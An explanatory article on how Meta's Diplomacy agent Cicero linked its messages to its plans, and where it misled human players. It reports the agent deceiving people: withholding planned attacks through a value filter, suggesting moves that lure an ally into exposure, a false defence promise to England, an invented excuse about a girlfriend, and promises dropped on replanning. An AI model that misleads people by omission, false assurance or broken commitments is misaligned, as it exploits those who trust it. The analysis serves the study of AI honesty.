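In one plan, England convoys an army to Belgium with French and German support and takes Norway in a way that Russia can accept. Given this plan, the model generates messages that ask France and Germany to support the move to Belgium, and tell Russia that England may have a chance there and would like help into Denmark the following year.

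In another plan, England convoys the army to Norway and sends a fleet into the Barents Sea, a hostile move against Russia. The model generates messages that tell Germany about both moves, ask France what the plan is for Belgium, and ask Russia, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?"

In the last plan, the army again goes to Norway, but England supports France into Belgium to keep Germany out. The model's message to France offers that support and adds that England will otherwise "probably poke Hol". Its message to Germany asks whether Germany is going to block Russia. Its message to Russia is word for word the same as under the hostile plan.

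The requests and offers clearly follow the plan, but the messages to Russia show that a message can be consistent with the plan and still leave out a lot. England does intend to put an army in Norway, so its question is sincere, but under the hostile plan Russia learns nothing from it about the fleet heading for the Barents Sea. Training the model on plans made it likely to write messages that agree with the plan, but not necessarily ones that tell recipients what they would most want to know.

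### What the expert raters found

To measure the effect, the researchers compared three versions of the dialogue model. The plain language model received only the conversation, another version also received the state of the game, and Cicero's version received the intent as well. Each generated a message for each of 126 situations from human games. Experts judged whether the message was consistent with the game state and with the plan for the next actions, and whether it was notably good compared with what an average person would write.

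| Model | Consistent with state | Consistent with plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| With game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With game state and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Adding intents cut the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to 9. This is the clearest result for intents and the most important one for Cicero's honesty. Intents also made four more messages consistent with the game state and ten more high quality, but both gains could easily be chance. Most of the improvement in consistency with the game state came from giving the model the game state as input.

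The plain model's messages were consistent with the plan about three-quarters of the time, even though it hadn't seen the plan. Many messages are probably too vague to contradict any plan, and the earlier conversation often suggests what a player will do. A score of 92.86% therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the messages told the recipient something true about Cicero's orders.

The raters were two expert Diplomacy players who had co-written the paper. They knew that a model had written every message but did not know which model. They had picked situations they found interesting, so the percentages may not hold for an ordinary turn. They rated the messages before Cicero's filters had removed any.

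The researchers also compared the models on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Lower is better. On messages held back from training, perplexity was 8.02 for the plain model, 7.94 with the game state and 7.70 with intents as well. Miller told SuperDataScience that the language is easier for a model to learn if it doesn't have to learn the rules at the same time. Another, simpler reason for the drop is that the intent model took each message as input when labelling it, so the label contained clues to the words that the dialogue model had to predict. The lower perplexity is good evidence that the model used the intents, but it doesn't show that they would help Cicero negotiate.

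Simulated games do not show that intents and filters improved Cicero's scores. Against six ordinary Ciceros, a version without them averaged 14.5%, close to an equal share among seven players. Against six imitation agents it averaged 35.5%, slightly more than the standard version, but Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages it sent, which those agents reward whatever the content.

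People would presumably be less forgiving, but a member of the team, writing as MetaAI_Official in an online question session in December 2022, said the researchers had run no human experiments with an unconditioned language model. They expected it to frustrate people, who would stop cooperating and soon realise that they were talking to an AI. That seems likely, given that the plain model's messages conflicted with the state of the game 38% of the time.

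### Matching a plan and keeping one

In all of this training, the dialogue model receives a plan and learns to write messages that fit it. It is scored only on how well it predicts what a person wrote, whether or not the sender went on to carry out the plan.

Suppose that in two human games, after identical conversations and in identical positions, England writes to France, "I'll support you into Holland". In one game England gives the support, and in the other it attacks France. The intent model isn't given either outcome, so it assigns both messages the same label, and the dialogue model is trained on the same pairing of message and plan each time. The researchers had a good reason for this design, which kept broken promises from weakening the match between messages and plans in the training data. But it also meant that the dialogue model could not learn from these examples that a promise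 should affect what the sender does next.

According to *AI Deception*, an honest commitment requires the speaker to be honest when making it and then to uphold it. Training on intents addresses only the first requirement. In the same question session, Andrew Goff, who supplied Diplomacy expertise for the project, wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and the plan changed later.

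The dialogue model could not have prevented such a change, since it does not control Cicero's orders. Its input includes the earlier promise, which may influence how it words the next message. But if the planner now gives it an intent that sends the fleet elsewhere, its training favours a message that fits the new plan.

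## How Cicero chose what to say and which messages to withhold

During a game, the planner supplies the intents that the intent model had to infer in training. Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and is about to write to Italy, whose army in Venice is next to the Austrian supply centre of Trieste.

### Building the intent

The intent starts with the orders that Austria currently plans to submit this turn. A player with several good plans could tell each neighbour a different one, so Cicero's planner was made to choose one, to keep its messages consistent with its moves. An ally who hears a different plan will support the wrong move. Bakhtin and colleagues write that using the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate".

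They also name two drawbacks: the training data contains few honest messages about hostile plans, and an honest message could tell the victim of an attack where to defend.

In the league, the plan behind a message could also be slightly out of date. To keep up with five-minute turns, the researchers ran each of Cicero's six conversations on its own machine. A new message from Russia did not interrupt the machine writing to Italy, so Cicero could send Italy a message that did not reflect what Russia had just said.

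Cicero then chooses the orders it will propose to Italy. An Italian action qualifies only if two models each give it at least a tenth of the probability they give their most likely action. One is the planner, which gives more probability to actions that fit the conversation or benefit Italy. The other is the imitation intent model, which predicts the actions that a person in Austria's position would have in mind when writing the next message. From the actions that qualify, Cicero picks the one with the highest expected score for itself, assuming that it plays its own planned orders. If none qualifies, it picks the imitation intent model's most likely action.

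The table below shows how this works, using invented numbers and covering only the army in Venice. The last two columns give Austria's expected score under two Austrian plans.

| Army in Venice | Planner | Imitation intent model | Austria attacks Turkey | Austria attacks Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 45% | 50% | 17% | 14% |
| Moves to Piedmont | 25% | 30% | 19% | 24% |
| Moves to Trieste | 20% | 2% | 12% | 15% |
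| Moves to Tuscany | 2% | 6% | 20% | 25% |

The cut-off is 4.5% for the planner and 5% for the imitation intent model. Italy's move to Tuscany fails the planner's cut-off because it does nothing for Italy. The move to Trieste fails the intent model's cut-off because people seldom propose attacks on themselves. If Austria is attacking Turkey, Cicero ranks Italy's move to Piedmont above holding, 19% to 17%. It will base its message to Italy on the move to Piedmont, even though the planner rates holding as more likely and gives an attack on Trieste a one in five chance.

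In a real exchange published by Meta, Cicero, playing Austria, suggests that Italy move from Venice to Piedmont. The move would help Italy hold off France, and according to Meta's commentary it would also make Austria safer, because the army in Venice could otherwise move into Trieste. Italy then offers support into the Aegean Sea. Cicero asks Italy to go to the Eastern Mediterranean instead, which ties Italy more closely to the alliance and leaves Austria less exposed.

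Meta describes Cicero's plans as "often" mutually beneficial. They aren't always, because Italy's interests matter only through the planner's probabilities, and the final choice depends on Cicero's score alone. In the last column of the table, Austria is about to attack Venice, and the rule picks Piedmont again, this time because the move leaves Venice empty for Austria to enter. A message suggesting the move would match the plan and contain no false statement, but it would lure Italy into exposing Venice to the attack.

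Later researchers have used Cicero's value function to help the person who receives such a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a system that translates a message into proposed orders and estimates what each side would gain or lose under alternative actions. It produces three measures, called bait, switch and edge, and passes them to a classifier along with the dialogue. In the paper's example, a weak Austria asks its ally Italy for help that would really serve to get Austria into Trieste. A human player might agree out of loyalty, without working out the consequences.

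The intent ends with a short continuation for both players, up to the next movement turn. Cicero gives the imitation intent model the orders already chosen for the current turn and takes the most likely continuation, instead of planning these later orders. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this saved time, and that good choices matter less here because the future position is so uncertain. The continuation is therefore a guess at what a person in Cicero's position would do next.

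In another of Meta's examples, Cicero makes a longer promise with little planning behind it. In the second turn of a game, it urges Italy to attack Turkey. Italy agrees but says it would need help in 1902, and Cicero replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" The intent for that message could cover moves no later than spring 1902, and the planner had not assessed even that turn. Cicero might still help Italy, but only if the planner selected moves that did so when the time came.

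### Removing nonsense and contradictions

The dialogue model often wrote messages that made no sense in the position, so Meta's researchers trained 16 classifiers to recognise mistakes. They made the training examples by damaging human messages, for instance by swapping the names of countries or having a weaker model fill in blanks. If any one classifier rated a message as likely enough to be a mistake, Cicero dropped it. In a set of 362 expert-labelled messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsensical ones.

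The filters also rejected many sensible messages. On the larger set used to adjust them, they flagged 63% of all messages, which works out to more than half of the sensible ones. In live games they removed 53% of messages. This was tolerable because the dialogue model could always write another.

Cicero used a separate test, called intent correspondence, to catch messages that made sense but contradicted its plan. A model that predicted a player's orders from the conversation estimated the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the message. If the message lowered that probability by more than 0.005, or half a percentage point, Cicero dropped it.

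Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans to attack Venice, and the model currently gives that action a probability of 6%. A promise to stay out of Venice might lower this to 1%, so Cicero would withhold the message. "I'm taking Venice" would raise the probability and pass the filter. A question about Turkey might lower it only to 5.8% and would also pass.

The researchers chose the threshold using 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero had sent in five games against people. Experts found that only 20 of them conflicted with the plan. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also removed about 238 of the others (24%), so it discarded about 18 consistent messages for every contradiction. If it had been running in those games, the share of contradictions among the messages sent would have fallen from 2.0% to about 0.9%.

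With only 20 contradictions to test on, the filter's true catch rate could be from about 40% to 85%. It may also be lower on new messages, since the researchers measured it on the same set they had used to choose the threshold. In live games, the filter removed 18.78% of the messages the dialogue model generated.

A Diplomacy expert also reviewed how the filter performed in five games Cicero played against itself. Most of the messages it removed were not clear contradictions, but the expert thought the conversations were better without them and described some as "generic waffle". The expert found no case where the filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero. This is weak evidence that honesty about current moves put Cicero at little disadvantage, though in these games it was talking only to copies of itself.

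The filter has two gaps that matter for promises. It checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a statement about next year passes unless it makes this turn's orders look less likely. The threshold, as the supplement describes it, is also an absolute drop in probability, so if the model gives the attack on Venice a probability of 0.4%, even a flat denial can't lower it by the required 0.5 percentage points. The filter is therefore weakest when an attack would be a complete surprise, which is when a false reassurance would do the most harm. An action's probability can also be low just because the player has many units, each with its own order.

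### Keeping plans from the players they would hurt

Neither of these tests stops Cicero from telling Italy about the attack on Venice, so Meta's researchers added a filter that estimates how each message would affect Cicero's score.

Cicero, playing Austria, evaluates eight candidate messages to Italy. It adds each one to the conversation, reruns piKL for both powers, and gets a new prediction of Italy's orders. A message's value is the expected score of Austria's planned orders against that prediction. Italy can't see those orders, so in the calculation it responds only to what the conversation suggests.

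In the table, the attack on Venice has a value of 24% if the Italian army leaves for Piedmont and 14% if it holds. Suppose these are Italy's only options. If the message "I'm taking Venice" makes Italy 90% likely to hold, the message has a value of 15%. If a question about Turkey leaves Italy 50% likely to hold, the question has a value of 19%.

The filter acts only when the choice of message seems to matter, meaning that the highest and lowest values differ by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of at least 1.1. The researchers expected this to happen about 15% of the time. Cicero then drops the three lowest-ranked messages and picks at random from the rest. The researchers chose this over always sending the highest-valued message because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. On these figures, the filter removes about 6% of candidates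 overall, and a message that gives away part of a plan can pass if three others rank lower.

piKL predicts that the recipient will turn down a bad move, so Cicero gains little by making absurd requests or offers that are too good to be true.

The researchers asked Diplomacy experts to compare accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations. When the experts had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, somewhat better than chance. This result reflects only the experts' preferences, and nobody published a test of Cicero's scores with only this filter switched off.

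When Cicero plans to cooperate, its filters mostly agree, since a partner who knows the plan can help with it. When it plans an attack, they conflict, because the correspondence filter tends to remove messages that deny the attack and the value filter tends to remove messages that reveal it. The remaining messages to Italy, such as the question about Turkey, hardly touch on the attack. Human habits also make Cicero less likely to mention it, because the dialogue model learned from people which parts of a plan to mention, and a separate model learned from them to predict whether to write to a player at all.

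### Mistakes that got through

The *Science* supplement includes a conversation between Cicero, playing Austria, and one of the paper's authors, playing Italy. Cicero asks whether Italy can move its army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy says that is the plan. Later Cicero writes that it is "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asks whether Italy will hold there. Italy protests that Cicero had suggested the move, but says Venice will hold, and Cicero replies that all is well.

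Bakhtin and colleagues present this as a contradiction that their filters should have caught. The nonsense classifiers had the best chance of doing so. The correspondence filter could do little, because the mistake concerned Italy's orders and Cicero's message need not have made Austria's own orders look less likely. The rule for choosing the recipient's orders may have contributed, since it picks whatever suits Cicero best at the time and its choice can change within a few messages, but this is only a guess because the supplement doesn't give the intents. A person in Italy's place would have had good reason to wonder what Austria wanted.

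Cicero also made things up about matters other than moves, which a test based on orders cannot detect. The human conversations it learned from were full of remarks about players' lives, other games and problems with the website. Meta's researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce such remarks, but this did not stop all of them. *AI Deception* reports that after a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

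The same survey describes a more serious case. Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. The survey calls this premeditated deception because the arrangement with Germany came first. An intent lists the orders for each turn, so it cannot represent a conditional promise, and the correspondence filter would have removed the promise only if it made France's current orders look less likely. The design therefore gave England little protection against such a false promise, whatever Cicero's plan was when it sent the message.

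Experts rated about 10% of a sample of Cicero's unfiltered messages as inconsistent with its plan or the game. The messages that players received were filtered, so they were probably better, but the researchers didn't repeat the ratings on filtered messages, so how much better is unknown. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch says the finding "suggests it's saying a lot of crap," which makes the problem sound worse than the evidence allows.

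### Omission and honesty

In the team's online question session, MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". That is a fair description of the design for statements about Cicero's own current orders, but it doesn't cover misleading people by leaving things out. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* points out that some top Diplomacy players deceive deliberately without ever saying anything untrue.

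Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that "deception exists on a spectrum". He said the team filtered out the most extreme forms, but the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information". For example, it would not tell a victim about a planned attack, and it might tell an ally only what the ally needed to know.

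Bakhtin and colleagues defend this by comparing it to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player who is about to play Rock should not say so. The comparison works well for two players at war, because neither expects the other to reveal an attack. Silence then leaves the victim uncertain without giving them a false belief.

The comparison with Rock-Paper-Scissors works less well for an ally, because players in that game have nothing to gain from cooperating and don't act on friendly advice. If Austria suggests that Italy move to Piedmont but doesn't mention its own plan to enter Venice, Italy may reasonably but wrongly infer that Venice is safe. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the commentator Gwern made a similar point, arguing that honesty is a property of a whole system and that honest parts can combine to produce deceptive actions.

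*AI Deception* defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, and does not require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own. On this definition, Cicero could be deceptive even if every sentence it sent was true. The value filter fits the part about purpose, because it ranks messages by how the recipient's likely response would affect Cicero's score. The researchers didn't measure how often the messages left people with false beliefs, so we can't tell whether the filter fits the rest of the definition.

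It isn't clear that hiding attacks helped Cicero much. In Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff recalls that as Cicero became more truthful, it gave away more attacks to their victims, and "It didn't matter!" He says it performed better even when it openly announced them. A victim who hears the attacker's exact moves can't tell whether the attacker will really make them, and an attacker who is frank about attacking is easier to believe when promising not to. Goff adds that Cicero usually answered direct questions honestly but learned on its own not to volunteer information. That explanation leaves out the value filter, which Cicero's developers added to stop leaks. Goff gives no figures, so his account doesn't show whether the filter was worth having.

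The filter could not have taken Goff's point about trust into account. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, is quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* giving a related reason for abandoning deception, which is that Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation. It had the same weakness when withholding information. When it compared messages to Italy, it counted the advantage of an undefended Venice but not the trust it would lose when Italy reread the conversation after the attack.

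## How plans changed after a message was sent

In the Venice example, Cicero had already planned its attack when it wrote to Italy. A message that is true when Cicero sends it can also become false by the end of the turn, because Cicero keeps planning while the players talk. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, identifies this replanning as the point where Cicero's strategy might change.

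### Replanning during a turn

Cicero replans after each message it sends or receives. The message is added to the conversation that the anchor model takes as input. Cicero then computes new anchor policies, predicts the other players' orders again, chooses its own action in response to those predictions, and builds new intents for its next messages. It gives the previous plan no special weight, even if it has just described that plan to another player.

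Plans can change many times in a turn. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages a game, and a game that runs to the end of 1908 has 16 turns with negotiation. That is about 18 messages a turn, exchanged within five minutes in the league.

Meta's researchers used some shortcuts to save time. If Cicero sent several messages without receiving one in between, it reused the same intents. If it received a message after sending one that turn, it kept its list of possible actions, added ten more for itself and ten for each player who had written, and recalculated the probabilities of all the actions. So in the league, Cicero's plans changed mainly in response to other players' messages.

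What other players said during a turn could affect Cicero's moves only because it replanned. In an example Bakhtin and colleagues give of replanning working as they intended, Cicero, playing France, offers to end its war with England and then chooses its moves to suit the reply.

When England refuses and Cicero attacks Edinburgh, Cicero breaks no promise, because it had only made an offer.

Cicero's moves match the conversation less closely when England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, and Cicero withdraws only the fleet. This is sensible play, but unless Cicero tells it otherwise, England might leave the Channel expecting the armies to go. The example ends before Cicero's next message, so it doesn't show whether Cicero corrects that expectation.

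### What the talk achieved

The league games give a rough measure of how much replanning helped Cicero work with other players. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero submitted with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions. The table shows averages per game.

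| Orders | Supports for other players | Supports that changed the result | Supports for another player's move | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 0.975 | 3.625 | 1.575 |
| Cicero, before talk | 5.775 | 1.100 | 3.550 | 2.075 |
| Cicero, after talk | 6.875 | 1.475 | 4.075 | 2.600 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 1.721 | 4.800 | 3.514 |

A support move is coordinated if the supported player made the move. The columns for coordinated supports and for supports that changed the result count both supports the player gave and supports the player received. The other two columns count only supports given.

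Over 40 games, Cicero's averages work out to 83 coordinated support moves before talking and 104 after. Talking therefore added 21, or about one every two games, which closed a little over a third of the gap between Cicero's early plans and human players. Bakhtin and colleagues give no margins of error, but the improvement is probably real because supports that changed the result also rose, from 44 to 59.

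Every row uses the same orders for the other players, who wrote them after talking to Cicero. Some of those players had presumably adjusted their moves to suit what Cicero told them later in the turn, which puts its early plans at a disadvantage. The comparison doesn't measure how well Cicero would have coordinated in a game without messages.

The table also does not count plans that moved away from something Cicero had said. If France's message persuades Cicero to support a French attack with an army it had promised to Germany a minute earlier, the table still records a success.

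### A promise on the next turn

Cicero's design does even less to make it keep promises about later turns. In the 1901 exchange described earlier, Cicero told Italy that it would be happy to help against Turkey in 1902. The intent behind that message may have included a guess at the orders for spring 1902. But the supplement describes no step that carries the guess into the next turn's planning, and Cicero works out a new plan when spring comes.

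The promise remains only as text in the conversation. The anchor model uses this text to predict what a person in Cicero's position would do. Since people often help after saying they will, the model should give the helpful orders a higher probability than it would have without the promise.

The model can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the board and recent orders as well as the messages, so late in a game with many messages, a promise from 1901 could be missing from its input. The dialogue model has the same limit, and in the supplement's sample of its training data, the researchers had cut short the conversation from earlier turns.

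The planner works out orders only for the current turn, so it never simulates a later conversation in which Italy asks why the promised help didn't come. The promise can affect Cicero's choice only through the anchor policies, which influence its predictions of Italy's moves and also bias its own choice slightly toward the action a person would probably choose.

### The price of dropping a plan

That slight preference sets a price on breaking a stated plan. Bakhtin and colleagues don't give a figure for it, but one follows from their rule for choosing Cicero's own action, which adds 0.003 times the logarithm of the action's anchor probability to its expected score. Write u for the expected score of an action and τ for its anchor probability. Cicero abandons the stated action for another one when

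u(other) − u(stated) > 0.003 × ln(τ(stated) / τ(other))

Suppose that after Cicero's promise, the anchor model gives the stated action a probability of 0.90 and the alternative 0.01. Cicero will then drop its stated plan if the alternative raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.01), or about 1.35 percentage points. An average player's score is 14.3%, so this threshold is a little under a tenth of that.

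The loss from breaking the plan is also small compared with the value of a supply centre. Suppose a game ends with six players on five centres each and the seventh on four. Each of the six scores 15.1%. If one of them had taken a centre from another of the six, its score would have been 21.4%. The loss is about a fifth of that gain.

The penalty rises only slightly when the alternative is much rarer, because the formula uses a logarithm. If people in Cicero's position would choose the alternative once in 10,000 times, the penalty is only 2.7 percentage points, provided the alternative is on the list of 35 actions.

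Only part of the penalty comes from the promise. Without it, the anchor model might still have given the same two actions probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, because people tend to play that way in such a position. The penalty for choosing the less common action would already have been about 0.5 percentage points. In this case, the promise adds less than 0.9 percentage points.

The formula compares complete actions, while a promise usually concerns only one or two units. Suppose 20 different actions would keep a truce, each with a probability of 0.045, and a single action with a probability of 0.01 would break it. The model still gives a 90% probability that a person will keep the truce. But Cicero compares the attack with each of the 20 actions separately, so the gain needed to favor the attack falls to about 0.45 percentage points. If the attack's probability is also split among many actions,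 the gain needed rises again.

Cicero's preference for moves consistent with its messages worked roughly as a tie-breaker. The supplement to the *Science* article says that Cicero preferred consistency "if multiple actions had similar predicted values". The main article makes the preference sound stronger than it was by describing Cicero as choosing its best response while remaining "as consistent as possible with its dialogue".

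The researchers kept the anchor weak so that Cicero could depart from the usual human move when that move was bad. If the anchor were ten times stronger, the penalty in the first example would be 13.5 percentage points, nearly an average player's whole score. Cicero would then make the moves it had promised much more often, but would also be easier to fool.

The anchor policy cannot record whether a probability comes from Cicero's own promise or from an opponent's trick, such as Russia's false thanks, so a higher anchor strength would keep Cicero's plans closer to both.

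### A trusting reply that triggers an attack

Under the same formula, Cicero could offer peace sincerely and then attack because the other player accepted. This is an inference from the published rule, using invented numbers rather than a real game.

Suppose Cicero and a neighbour share a border. Keeping a truce is worth 0.16 to Cicero. Attacking is worth 0.20 if the neighbour has left the border empty and 0.12 if an army is there. If p is the predicted chance that the border is empty, attacking has an expected score of 0.12 + 0.08p.

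Attacking has a higher expected score than keeping the truce when p is above 0.50. But with anchor probabilities of 0.90 for the truce and 0.01 for the attack, Cicero switches to attacking only if that raises its expected score by more than 0.0135, which happens when p is above about 0.67. The table shows Cicero's plan during two possible conversations.

| Point in the conversation | Chance of an empty border | Expected score of attack | Gain over truce | Plan |
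|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero offers a truce | 0.55 | 0.164 | 0.004 | Keep the truce |
| Neighbour sends a suspicious reply | 0.25 | 0.140 | −0.020 | Keep the truce |
| Neighbour sends a trusting reply | 0.85 | 0.188 | 0.028 | Attack |

When Cicero offers the truce, it plans to keep it, so the message is true. If the neighbour answers that they don't trust Cicero and will leave an army on the border, Cicero keeps the truce. If they trust Cicero and answer "Great, I'll send everything east", it raises its estimate of p to 0.85 and plans an attack.

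Two other effects would make this less likely. The trusting reply could change Cicero's anchor policy, because people who have just reached an agreement usually keep it. If the probabilities became 0.95 for the truce and 0.005 for the attack, the threshold would rise only to about 0.70. The second effect is larger: a neighbour whose armies have all gone east may be helping to defeat a common enemy, which would make the truce worth more to Cicero. If the truce were worth 0.18 with an empty border and 0.14 with an occupied one, the threshold would be about 0.84.

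In the war between France and England, a trusting reply instead leads Cicero to withdraw its fleet. Bakhtin and colleagues say both players would benefit from ending that war. A more trusting partner is at risk only when Cicero would gain more from an open border than from peace.

The sequence also differs from the usual human trick of offering peace to clear the way for an attack. The filter ranks messages by value on the assumption that Cicero will play its current plan, which at this point is the truce. In the example, the truce is worth 0.16 wherever the neighbour's army goes, so the filter doesn't rank a message higher for tempting the army away. Cicero would arrive at the attack through steps that were each honest at the time, though the neighbour would have trouble telling this from the deliberate trick.

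This fits the team's account of Cicero's broken agreements. In the online question session, MetaAI_Official said that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed because it "may change its mind about what moves to make", and that this change can be a direct result of the discussion.

Readers can look for real cases in the published records. *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to a copy of the released code, lists files of Cicero's games, including its conversations with people who agreed to release them. It also gives "br_corr_bilateral" as the developers' internal name for the part of the planner that makes the separate predictions and combines them. The formula alone can't show how often plans changed this way in practice. Measuring that requires games against people, such as the ones in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

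### Why Cicero might not send a correction

Cicero may drop a plan without warning the partner who was counting on it, because the part of the system that decides when to send a message has no access to the plan.

The message scheduler is a model that Meta's researchers trained on human games to predict whether and when a player will write to another. Its input includes the board and the conversation but not Cicero's intents. The researchers left those out because of infrastructure limits and to make it simpler to run conversations in parallel. If Cicero's plan for France changes from a truce to an attack, the scheduler's input therefore stays the same. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, Cicero could say too little when its plan called for a message.

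The scheduler reconsidered whether to write to France when France wrote to Cicero, but not when another player did. If a message from Russia persuaded Cicero to change its plan and attack France, that message would not prompt the scheduler to reconsider writing to France.

The researchers added two rules to make Cicero more talkative. In the first two game years, it tried to send every player at least one message at the start of each turn. In any year, it also tried to write to a player if its initial intent for the turn had one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two years, this second rule applied to at least one player in 65.5% of turns. Neither rule applied when Cicero dropped a plan halfway through a turn.

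Cicero also couldn't correct a message in time if its plan changed in the last few seconds of a turn, because it sent each message after 15 seconds or after the time it took to replan and write, whichever was longer. The researchers set this delay because the human records didn't show when each turn began or ended, so the scheduler often chose to send messages too close to the deadline or after it. They used the scheduler only to decide whether Cicero should write.

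Even if the scheduler calls for a message, Cicero's filters may remove the correction. The value filter tends to reject messages that reveal an attack. Another rule, meant to stop dull conversations, removes any message of fewer than 20 characters if Cicero's previous message to the same player that turn was also that short. For example, Cicero could not follow "Sounds good!" with "Change of plans" in the same turn.

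The best way for a player to find out about a change is to ask. The question makes Cicero replan and prompts the scheduler to consider a reply, and any reply is based on the new plan. *On the Diplomacy AI*, another LessWrong commentary, similarly says that Cicero was programmed not to mislead on purpose but would readily go back on its word. It argues that someone who knew this could exploit it by checking in every turn.

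That seems right, but the commentary bases its view of Cicero's play largely on one sample game, with six bots and a human, and doesn't test the tactic. The filters may leave only a vague reply, which a careful player could still treat as a warning. A clear reply is more reassuring, but it can still become false if another message arrives before the deadline.

### Seven machines

In the league, Cicero ran its conversation with each of the six other players on a separate machine, and only a message from that player could interrupt that conversation. Some messages may therefore have been out of date before Cicero sent them. Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, and in a five-minute turn, new messages often arrive faster than that. If every new message had made Cicero start again, it might never have finished one.

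A seventh machine updated Cicero's orders as the conversation went on. Each of the seven machines had eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run neural networks), for a total of 56. In *Bots are broken tonight* (2023), a thread on webDiplomacy's forum, a user recalls Noam Brown saying in an interview that Cicero needed that number.

Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, intends to keep its army in Trieste, and the machine writing to Italy begins a message that says so. Ten seconds later, Russia threatens Budapest. The seventh machine replans and sends the army there. The machine writing to Italy continues its message, so Italy reads that the army is staying in Trieste even though Cicero has already decided to move it.

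Bakhtin and colleagues describe such messages as "slightly stale". They don't report how many there were or how many stated a plan that Cicero had already dropped. Two machines with the same messages may also have arrived at different plans, because the planner draws its candidate actions partly at random, which could change the outcome of a close decision. The supplement doesn't discuss this. The team's claim that Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them therefore needs a small qualification for the league, since the plan behind a message and the plan behind the orders came from different machines.

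### The missing model of reputation

A human player tempted to break a truce has to consider how that will affect the rest of the game. The victim may retaliate for years of game time, even at their own expense, and may never accept another offer. Meta illustrated what makes Diplomacy hard with a judgement of this kind, in which a player accepts less now to keep an ally who may help more on the next turn.

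Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero had no explicit model of this, but Meta's announcement describes Cicero as able to work out that it will need a certain player's support later and then to "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Cicero may sometimes have appeared to do this, because its language model learned from people who do, but the published planner contains no such step.

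The planner does account indirectly for some of the harm a betrayal can do to the betrayer. The value function takes recent orders as input, and it was trained on games in which the simulated players stayed close to human habits. If people usually retaliate after an attack, the value function should rate the attacker's position lower. It may even give an especially low rating after an attack on a player who has just given support, since both the support and the attack appear in the orders. But it applies no penalty for the broken promise itself, so in the truce example the attack would be worth the same 0.20 if Cicero had never mentioned a truce.

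Cicero can also respond to lost trust after it attacks another player. On the next turn, the victim may write that Cicero lied. With this accusation as input, the anchor model should predict more hostility, as it did when England told France that it couldn't trust France, and Cicero can prepare its defences. The model does not make that prediction on the turn when Cicero decides whether to attack.

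Anonymity spared Cicero some of the consequences of betraying players. A summary in the discussion of *On the Diplomacy AI* lists anonymity and one-off games among Cicero's advantages. Some people played in the league many times, but usernames were hidden during play, so a person Cicero had betrayed in one game would not recognise it in the next. Within a game, however, that person still dealt with the same power every turn and could warn the other five players in conversations that Cicero never saw.

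## How often Cicero's moves matched its words

In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that the agent would be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. But in the next paragraph they say it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Mike Lewis, one of the Cicero paper's authors, made the stronger claim in a 2022 tweet, when Meta introduced Cicero. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, Lewis wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The tweet described a design aim and included the main exception. *AI Deception* quotes only "never intentionally backstab" and attributes it to the Cicero paper's authors in general, though it later argues that a change of mind can't explain one of its examples.

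Some early coverage went further than either claim. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, citing a close reading of the *Science* paper, states that Cicero does not go back on its deals and "always plays straight". That claim does not appear in the paper, and Cicero could not have guaranteed that it would keep its deals, because it replanned after every message.

Researchers can check whether Cicero kept its word by comparing its messages with its orders. But a transcript doesn't show what Cicero planned at the moment it sent a message, so they would also need a record of those plans to find out whether it ever planned a betrayal while promising the opposite.

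### Counting broken commitments

Most of the evidence on whether Cicero kept its word comes from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. The researchers ran 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. They recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid each at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, and everyone knew in advance that some players were AI.

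Before each round of talks, the human players entered their planned moves. They could then mark each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

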